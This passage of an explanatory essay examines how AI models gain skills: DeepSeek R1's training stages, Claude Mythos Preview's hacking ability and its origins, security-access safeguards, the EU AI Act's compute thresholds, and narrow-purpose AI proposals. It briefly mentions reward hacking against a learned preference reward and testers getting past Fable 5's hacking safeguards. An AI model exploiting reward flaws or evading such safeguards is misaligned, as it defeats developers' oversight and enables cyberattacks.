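DeepSeek's results suggest that rewarding a model in a few easily checked subjects, such as mathematics, gives it broad skills only to a limited extent. R1-Zero was good at mathematics but poor at following instructions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within its reasoning. DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, from the same base model in several stages. The table gives scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage. The "Everyday requests" scores are from AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's.

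| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after rewards for reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after about 800,000 examples of reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after rewards for reasoning and for people's preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

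Rewards for reasoning added 15 points on the AIME but only 0.3 on following instructions and 5.7 on everyday requests. The largest gain on everyday requests came in the last stage, when DeepSeek added a reward for answers that users would prefer. A program cannot check preference directly, so DeepSeek used another model to estimate it. DeepSeek used this reward only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with longer use the model being trained could learn to exploit flaws in the estimate.

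DeepSeek's models are only one family, but *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that were strong at mathematics. The tests covered other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, programming and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Some models were better at these too, while others' gains were limited to mathematics. The training method made a difference. In a controlled comparison using only mathematical data, reinforcement learning mostly preserved or improved other skills, whereas fine-tuning on worked solutions often damaged them.

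This result helps explain why people disagree about transfer. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it may change the model less than training it to copy someone else's solutions. A model can also get better at reasoning about science without improving at conversation.

Company announcements can make transfer look larger than it is. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say that Google's success at programming built directly on its olympiad result two months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI used one reinforcement learning system for its olympiad model, for an agent that carries out tasks in ChatGPT, and for a model that came second in a programming contest. But a training method can work in several fields even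 if skills learned in one don't carry over to the others. If the developers also supplied programming problems with tests, they were training for programming directly.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that the most important property of a task is whether someone can verify the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* quotes his view that older software automates what people can specify and that neural networks automate what people can verify. People can verify results in mathematics, programming and parts of computer security. For other work, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that the model generalises.

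Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described the result in November 2026 as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. DeepSeek's experience suggests one reason. The company could keep rewarding correct answers for thousands of training steps, but it had to stop rewarding pleasing ones after a few hundred. Open-ended skills can still improve, as R1's did greatly on everyday requests once DeepSeek trained it for them. But a perfect olympiad score is weak evidence of how well a model will write a business plan or judge a difficult personal situation.

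### General models with mathematical training

Google's 2025 model was a general one with some preparation for the contest. Luong and Lockhart say that Google gave it extra reinforcement learning using problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Google also gave it access to a selected collection of good solutions and included general hints on IMO problems in its instructions.

OpenAI describes its own model as more general. Jerry Tworek, a researcher at the company, said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". But a model could have a great deal of training in mathematics without any preparation for a particular contest. The critic Gary Marcus asked how OpenAI had trained the model, and the company did not publish the details.

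The same distinction applies to a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had based his best arrangement on a square grid, and mathematicians believed that nobody could do much better. The model found a better arrangement using methods from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. OpenAI (2026) says that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, which the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. That rules out a specialised prover like AlphaProof, but the model's training could still have included many mathematical rewards among rewards for other things.

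Such a model can also be used for general or specific purposes, however it was trained. In May the researchers were trying the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. For Navier–Stokes they directed thousands of agents at one question and chose which ideas to pass between them. Formal proof also had a different role than in 2024, when AlphaProof used Lean to search for its proofs and to learn from them. OpenAI's agents found their proof before another model translated it into Lean.

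The developers wanted both breadth and mathematical skill, but few people predicted how soon a general model would win olympiad gold. Traders on prediction markets put the chance of an AI doing so by the end of 2025 at under 20%, though on slightly stricter terms. In June 2025, a month before the contest, the mathematician Terence Tao said IMO problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time. He pointed out that nobody could hire enough people to grade the long proofs a model would write during training. DeepSeek avoided that problem by scoring only final answers, which is not enough to grade an olympiad proof. OpenAI has not explained how it rewarded proofs written in ordinary language.

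These models are therefore general, but their skill at mathematics does not come only from learning to predict text. Google and DeepSeek trained their models specifically for mathematics, and OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to judge how much it did the same. Luong and Lockhart say that Google is also still developing its specialised provers, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and they expect the most useful tools to combine fluent language with formal verification.

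## Claude Mythos Preview and the source of its security skills

On 7 April 2026, six months before Moonshot tried to remove hacking from its programming model, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a general-purpose model. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic would not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws in that software before others had equally capable models.

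A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could misuse, and an exploit is working code that misuses it. Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, and these skills led Anthropic to withhold the model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and that they "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

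### How large the change was

Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages, and the next version of Firefox fixed them. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to write exploits for the old flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way 29 more times. The test left out some of a real browser's defences.

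Two harder tests from universities gave similar results. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ExploitGym, which has 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws within the time limit and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview wrote complete exploits for 21, and no other model wrote any with the same set-up.

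The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller difference. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

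The increase from 2 exploits to 181 looks much more dramatic than the one from 16 steps to 22, partly because of how exploits are scored. An exploit counts only if every step in it works, so a modest gain on each step can produce a large jump in the total, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for arithmetic. The exploit count therefore makes the change in underlying skill look more abrupt than it was, though the improvement still matters to anyone whose software is at risk.

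Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests into one index. Mythos Preview reached its score about 7 months earlier than a straight line through earlier scores since early 2025 would predict, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend. A forecaster could have expected models to get better at hacking, but not this much by April. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

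### Finding more flaws or spending more on the search

Epoch AI's estimate is mostly about writing exploits. The group is much less sure how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws.

Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This is only partial evidence, because recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program.

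The programming library curl is a better comparison, because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than the earlier tools had. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

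In other well-tested software, Mythos Preview did find flaws that people had missed for many years. Carlini and colleagues describe one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed. Nobody had reported the flaws before, so the model cannot have found them by remembering published reports, but this doesn't show what kind of training produced its skill.

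### The case that security was a target

A competing explanation is that Anthropic trained the model on security tasks with reinforcement learning. This is a guess made without inside information, but there are good reasons to take it seriously.

Mythos Preview's security scores rose dramatically, its programming scores rose substantially, and its scores in most other areas rose less. A larger model with more pretraining usually gets somewhat better at many things. When a model suddenly gets much better at one thing, developers have often trained it on similar tasks, as they did for mathematics and programming contests.

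Hacking is also well suited to verifiable rewards, because a program can check whether an exploit worked, and checking is far easier than writing one. Open-source software provides almost unlimited practice targets. Carlini and colleagues searched mainly for errors in how programs handle memory, partly because software can confirm these automatically. Opus 4.6 reported 112 such bugs to Firefox, and all of them were real.

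Anthropic already tested its models' hacking skills for safety reasons, and it could have turned similar tests into training tasks. Reinforcement learning requires a model that succeeds at the tasks at least occasionally, and Opus 4.6 did.

If this explanation is right, other developers could reach the same level with smaller models by building similar tasks, but if Anthropic's is, they would first need models as generally capable as Mythos Preview.

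### What the scores can and cannot settle

The uneven improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mythos Preview also improved a great deal outside security. It scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real programming problems, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Mythos Preview was also above the trend on Anthropic's general capability index, which he attributes to its size. Because small gains on each step of an exploit test produce a large gain in the total, a broad improvement could look like one specific to security.

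Some evidence suggests that much of the skill came late in training. According to Epoch AI, an early copy of Mythos Preview had security scores close to GPT-5.5's, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. The April version also finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the model had failed to do in the AI Security Institute's first report. Pretraining alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result. But developers also train models for programming and long independent work in the later stages, so the skill could have come from deliberate security training or as a side effect of this more general training.

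Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train these skills could also be true even if the model's reinforcement learning tasks included many security fixes. Security material can get into a general model's training tasks without anyone planning it, as happened at Moonshot. A large collection of programming tasks will include some that ask a model to fix a security bug, and rewarding the fix also rewards understanding the bug.

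### Opus 5, a model without security training

The closest thing to an experiment came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training both Opus 5 and the previous model, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. The table compares these two models with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. OSS-Fuzz tests whether a model can find an unknown flaw in open-source software and then exploit it.

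| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 61.5% or 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench, simulated operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

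Anthropic reported a higher OSS-Fuzz figure for Opus 4.8 in June than in July, so it is unclear how much Opus 5 improved at finding flaws. It clearly improved at exploiting them, writing working exploits about six times as often as Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test. Anthropic had not deliberately trained either model to do this.

This is the best evidence for Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. It shows that a model can make a very large jump in exploit-writing without security training, so the jump in April does not prove that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in security.

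But Opus 5 remained well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, even though it was about as good at finding flaws and better on some programming tests. If exploit-writing depended only on programming, reasoning and autonomy, the gap would probably be smaller. Security training for Mythos 5 would explain the gap. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes it partly to training that Anthropic avoided giving Opus 5.

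Model size could also explain some of the gap. Opus 5 may be smaller, since Anthropic charges half as much for it as for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The gap also depends on the test. The AI Security Institute found the two models similarly capable of attacking simulated company networks. Opus 5 completed a 32-step attack in 8 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 6 of 10.

Opus 5 was also an imperfect test because its training data included text generated by other models, which Anthropic does not name in its description of the data. If a Mythos model wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have picked up part of that model's security skill from it.

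In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic describes the training data in general terms and does not say, in the sections on training and security, whether the model practised security tasks. The company's explicit statement about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 may suggest that its other models did have such training, but it could equally be meant to reassure customers about models that anyone can use.

On this evidence, general improvement probably accounts for most of Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws and a large part of its skill at exploiting them. It is still unclear whether training on security tasks also helped. Anthropic could settle this by publishing what kinds of tasks it used in reinforcement learning, how many involved security, and what the model was rewarded for. It could also run the Firefox test on copies of the model saved throughout training. A sudden rise when security tasks were introduced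 would suggest that they helped, while a rise during ordinary programming training would support Anthropic's explanation. The most convincing test would be to train the same model with and without security tasks. This would be expensive at full size, but a smaller pair of models could show how much the tasks add.

### The attempt to hold back Opus 4.7

Anthropic also tried to separate hacking skill from programming skill. A week after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Opus 4.7 to the public. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security skills, that is, to weaken them while leaving other skills intact. The announcement does not describe the method.

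The table compares the result with those of the models immediately before and after it. The programming scores come from The Decoder, and the security scores come from the model's system card, as reported by Mowshowitz. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
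| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% | – |
| Firefox, working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 was much better than Opus 4.6 at programming but no better on two of the security tests, as expected if its security skills had been successfully reduced. In programming, Opus 4.7 closed about 45% of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If it had closed the same share of the gap on CyberGym, it would have scored about 78%, or 5 points higher than it did, which gives a rough idea of the size of the reduction.

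The effort may not have achieved even this much. Security scores need not rise in proportion to programming scores, and Cybench scores were too close to the maximum to show a difference. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 made partial progress about twice as often as Opus 4.6, so some of the relevant skill had grown. Most importantly, these results do not include a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, so nobody can tell whether the effort worked or the model would have scored similarly anyway.

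The low scores did not last in later models. By July, Opus 5 produced working exploits in more than half of its attempts at the Firefox test. Anthropic says it avoided security training for that model, so leaving out security tasks was not enough to keep the skill low. The result does not show that active reduction fails in stronger models, because Anthropic does not say it tried to reduce the skill again.

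### When a useful skill and a harmful one are the same

Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Finding a flaw takes the same understanding of code as repairing one, as was also the case with Moonshot's model. Anthropic left security tasks out of Opus 5's training, but Opus 5 still became about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

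Giving a model a narrow purpose may not prevent it from developing unwanted skills. For example, a developer could give a model the clear purpose of helping people write reliable software, and test the model against it. But a model that served this purpose well would also be good at finding flaws in other people's software.

Writing exploits seems easier to separate, judging by the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but defenders also use exploits to prove that suspected flaws are real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. Maintainers of free software often have little time to check reports, so fewer false alarms may help them as much as a longer list of flaws would. They would lose this benefit if a developer completely removed a model's ability to write exploits.

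Even if training cannot separate the uses, a developer can still control who uses the model and for what. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards that detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Approved organisations can use Mythos 5 without those safeguards. Anyone may ask Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but its safeguards block requests to write exploits. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of wider access.

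Such controls are imperfect. Within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5's safeguards, testers at the AI Security Institute got the model to answer individual questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. The safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic expected Opus 5's safeguards to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, partly because Opus 5's allow searches for software flaws.

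They also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anthropic cannot restrict a model that another company builds, and Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Carlini and colleagues hope that defenders will eventually benefit more than attackers, as they did from earlier automated software-testing tools. In the meantime, defenders have to find and fix flaws before attackers can use similar models to exploit them.

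## The EU AI Act: regulating by purpose and by generality

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. The European Union also regulates such models, through the AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 to regulate AI systems by what they are for. The version the EU adopted in June 2024 also has separate rules for models that can do many things, whatever their makers intended.

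### Sorting systems by purpose

EU product-safety law regulates products according to their intended use. A company that makes lifts or toys states the intended use, assesses the risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse, and shows before sale that the product meets the requirements. The Commission took the same approach to AI, proposing to ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, and leave most others alone. A system would be high-risk if it served as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose was on a list that included hiring, school admissions, credit and policing. Software that matches faces would therefore have to meet few requirements if sold for sorting holiday photographs, but strict ones if sold for identifying suspects.

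A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme. GPT-3 could write advertisements or rank job applicants, but OpenAI had not built it specifically for either. Taken literally, the first draft required almost nothing of such a model until somebody gave it a listed purpose, and that person might know little about how it worked. As Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, general-purpose models were not in that draft, and lawmakers added them as generative AI spread.

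### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Council, which represents the member governments, at first wanted to leave general-purpose systems out. Under its compromise text of November 2021, releasing such a system would not by itself bring it under the law, and whoever gave it a regulated purpose would be responsible. By December 2022, the Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, with the details to follow. A developer could still avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in the system's instructions.

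Large developers wanted most of the responsibility to fall on the companies using their models. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. In an April 2023 brief from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, more than 50 researchers and organisations argued against an exemption. They pointed out that the original developer makes choices about data and design that later companies can't easily inspect or undo, and said that a standard legal disclaimer should not free the developer from responsibility.

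In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on "foundation models" themselves, including a duty to assess and reduce foreseeable risks before release. France, Germany and Italy objected in November that the risks came from applications rather than the underlying technology, and proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead. In December the negotiators compromised on modest duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

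### The three definitions

The final text of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. Its instructions, advertising and technical documents all count as evidence of the purpose, so it can't call a product a writing aid in the manual and sell it as a hiring tool.

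*Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can do many different kinds of task competently, and that other companies can build into a variety of products. The definition mentions training on large amounts of unlabeled data, but only as an example. It excludes models that a developer is still researching and has not released.

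The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the models.

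The first definition depends on what the provider says a system is for, and the other two depend on what a model can do. None of them depends on whether developers targeted a skill or it arose as a by-product, so regulators can count Mythos Preview's hacking skill without settling the argument about how the model acquired it.

### The compute threshold

A developer can't test a model's abilities before training it, but it can estimate how much computation the training will take. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The usual estimate is:

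training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and backpropagation takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The table applies the same estimate to other models.

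| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | 50 billion | about 570 billion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-R1's base model | 37 billion used for each token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The example model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The example model with more text | 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

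This formula covers only pretraining. The legal total also includes later training and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the example model could still exceed the threshold during reinforcement learning.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. As Tech Jacks Solutions explains, a model that can generate language normally counts if its training used more than 10²³ operations. By this test BloombergGPT would probably be a general-purpose model, even though Bloomberg chose half its training data for finance. But the threshold is only a guide, and a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however large it is. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller version of a model also counts if the larger model it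 came from does.

A provider whose model will cross the upper line must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of finding out. The provider can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission can also assign a model that falls below the line to the higher category. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data.

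### From a general model to a hiring tool

Suppose a developer releases the 70-billion-parameter model for general use, and another company builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model and, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model were above the threshold, the developer would also have to address risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

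The second company is the provider of a high-risk system, because screening applicants is on the list. It must manage the tool's risks, meet standards for data quality, keep records, test accuracy and security, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The company can carry out the required assessment of a hiring tool without an outside inspector. The employer who uses the tool must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants about it.

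The second company might also fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens of old job applications, which would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. That threshold would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations here, 50,000 times what the fine-tuning would take. The original developer therefore keeps its duties for the model, and the second company is responsible for the tool.

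The second company can't do all this without the developer's help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the two to agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will provide. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

The responsibilities change if someone gives a finished product a new purpose. Suppose an employer buys a general chatbot for writing emails and starts using it to rank applicants. The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties as the company that built the hiring tool. The chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that system, but it must supply documents, disclose known weaknesses and give the employer access for testing.

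However, Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the maker owes none of this help if it expressly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is close to the disclaimer that the AI Now brief opposed. A sentence in the chatbot's terms could leave the employer with all the duties of a provider and no right to the information needed to meet them. Model developers still have a separate duty to inform companies that build products on their models.

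### What applies in December 2026

The 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules and added two bans.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the 2024 Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
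| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the developer of the example model already has duties under the Act, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The high-risk duties have not yet started for the company that built the hiring tool or for the employer, but data-protection and discrimination law still apply to both. The Commission originally planned to regulate AI by purpose. Most of those rules are not yet in force, while the rules for general models, which were added later, are.

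The delay happened mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise high-risk systems were not ready on time. The Act requires these systems to be accurate, but companies had no agreed European standard for showing that theirs were. The engineering view depends on having such a check, and writing one took longer than legislators expected, even for systems with a stated purpose.

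The delay may also have a lasting effect, because a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. A company that regularly replaces the language model inside its tool may find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly. Tools for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

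The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. These summaries could help outsiders judge where a model's skills came from, which Rogers and Luccioni argued is impossible when developers keep their data secret. But a general summary of the training text would not show whether a company had rewarded its model for writing exploits, for instance.

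Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

### A ban that combines both approaches

The new bans on sexual images apply to a provider if making such images is the system's intended purpose. They also apply if the system's design, training or abilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. This second test would cover an image generator sold for advertising if users could easily make it undress people in photographs, even if that ability was an unplanned by-product of broad training.

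The test depends on whether someone could have foreseen the ability, which is often difficult for a new skill. It is easier here because people already know that image generators can do this and can test for it. Wang and colleagues had suggested a similar rule, requiring image generators to have filters against sexual images of real people. They usually prefer rules about uses, but these images cause immediate harm and are hard to remove once they spread.

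### Computation as a stand-in for ability

Wang and colleagues are more sceptical of compute thresholds. A threshold can miss harmful systems that need little computation, such as a bot that spreads false information, and include harmless ones that need a lot, such as a climate model. Including harmless systems is less of a problem under the EU Act, because a climate model that does nothing else is not a general-purpose model. Missing harmful ones is harder to avoid. By the estimate above, DeepSeek-R1's base model used about a third of the computation needed to reach the upper threshold, yet DeepSeek trained it to do very well at competition mathematics.

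Companies may also change their methods to avoid a rule. Wang and colleagues compare this with EU law on genetically modified crops, which applied to one way of altering DNA. Some seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and bred crops that had similar commercial traits and may be no safer. An AI developer could similarly stop training just below 10²⁵ operations and let the finished model reason for longer. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as longer reasoning. Kaplan raised a similar objection to limits on pretraining loss.

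The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, contain much of the reply. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that developers have to reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. A test of abilities can't warn them that early, because developers still struggle to predict when a new skill will appear. According to Bengio and colleagues, more training computation also continues to improve models, so the measure is rough but not arbitrary. The Commission can change the threshold and add other measures as methods improve.

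This reply works if the threshold only decides which models regulators examine first. It would be a poor test of safety, and regulators who relied on it alone would miss capable models below the line. Wang and colleagues themselves accept technical thresholds when rules about uses would be impractical, the danger is severe and plausibly comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They think dangers such as help with biological weapons might qualify, and the Act's higher category also covers that danger.

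### The policing study

The Act applies the same high-risk requirements to the hiring tool whether its maker trained a small model for the job or wrote a prompt for a general one. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that requirements of this kind suit only models trained for one job. They study policing, where earlier AI systems did a single task, such as matching faces or estimating whether someone would reoffend. To build such a system, developers have to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure errors, and they can then compare error rates across groups. Much of the safety work is therefore part of building the tool. A police force that uses a general model can skip all of these steps, including the error checks.

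The problem is worst when the output is prose. A case summary can be entirely true and still mislead by omitting a fact. A model might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and a comparison of error rates would not reveal this. The model can also write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

Official guidance usually relies on a person to check the output. That works for a face-matching score, because an officer can add information the system lacks, such as where the suspect was that day. But an officer has to read the whole file to find an omission in a summary, so the summary saves no time. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight.

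They also doubt that anyone can reliably sort uses into high and low stakes. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. This is a problem for any law that classifies a system by its purpose at the time of sale.

Relins and Birks recommend that public services use a narrow tool where one is feasible and record their reasons where it is not. They want police forces to stop using general models in operations until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for specific police tasks. They would treat any product built on a general model as general-purpose AI, even if it is presented as a narrow tool.

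That last recommendation goes too far for some products. If a hiring tool can output only "invite" or "reject", its maker can test it on 2,000 past applications and compare its errors for men and women, just as Li and colleagues could score GPT-4 on labelled headlines. The test works regardless of how the underlying model learned to read, though the maker should repeat it whenever the model changes. The case for the recommendation is much stronger for a tool that writes a paragraph about each applicant.

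Checking a sample can help even for prose. Suppose police officers redo 100 of 10,000 summaries from scratch and find that five of the originals leave out something important. The error rate is then probably between 2% and 11%, and finding this out took only 1% of the work of redoing them all. But several hundred more summaries may be bad, and the force would not know which ones.

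## Proposals to build AI for set purposes

Relins and Birks want police forces to use narrow tools wherever they can. Others would extend this principle to AI in general, including the most capable systems. They disagree about whether to narrow a system's job, its training, or its freedom to act without asking a person.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. Earlier writing on AI risk had mostly pictured a superintelligence as a single rational agent with goals of its own. A service produces a limited result using limited time and resources, according to the discussion site LessWrong. A superhuman translator would qualify because it stops once it has translated a document, whereas an agent told to make a company as profitable as possible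 has no such stopping point.

The collection could meet any need because one of its services would build new ones. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and no existing service does this. A development service could gather the data, train and test a model, and deliver the predictor. The hospital would get the same predictor a general agent could have provided, without anyone building a system that pursues its own plans for years. Drexler concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value" over the collection.

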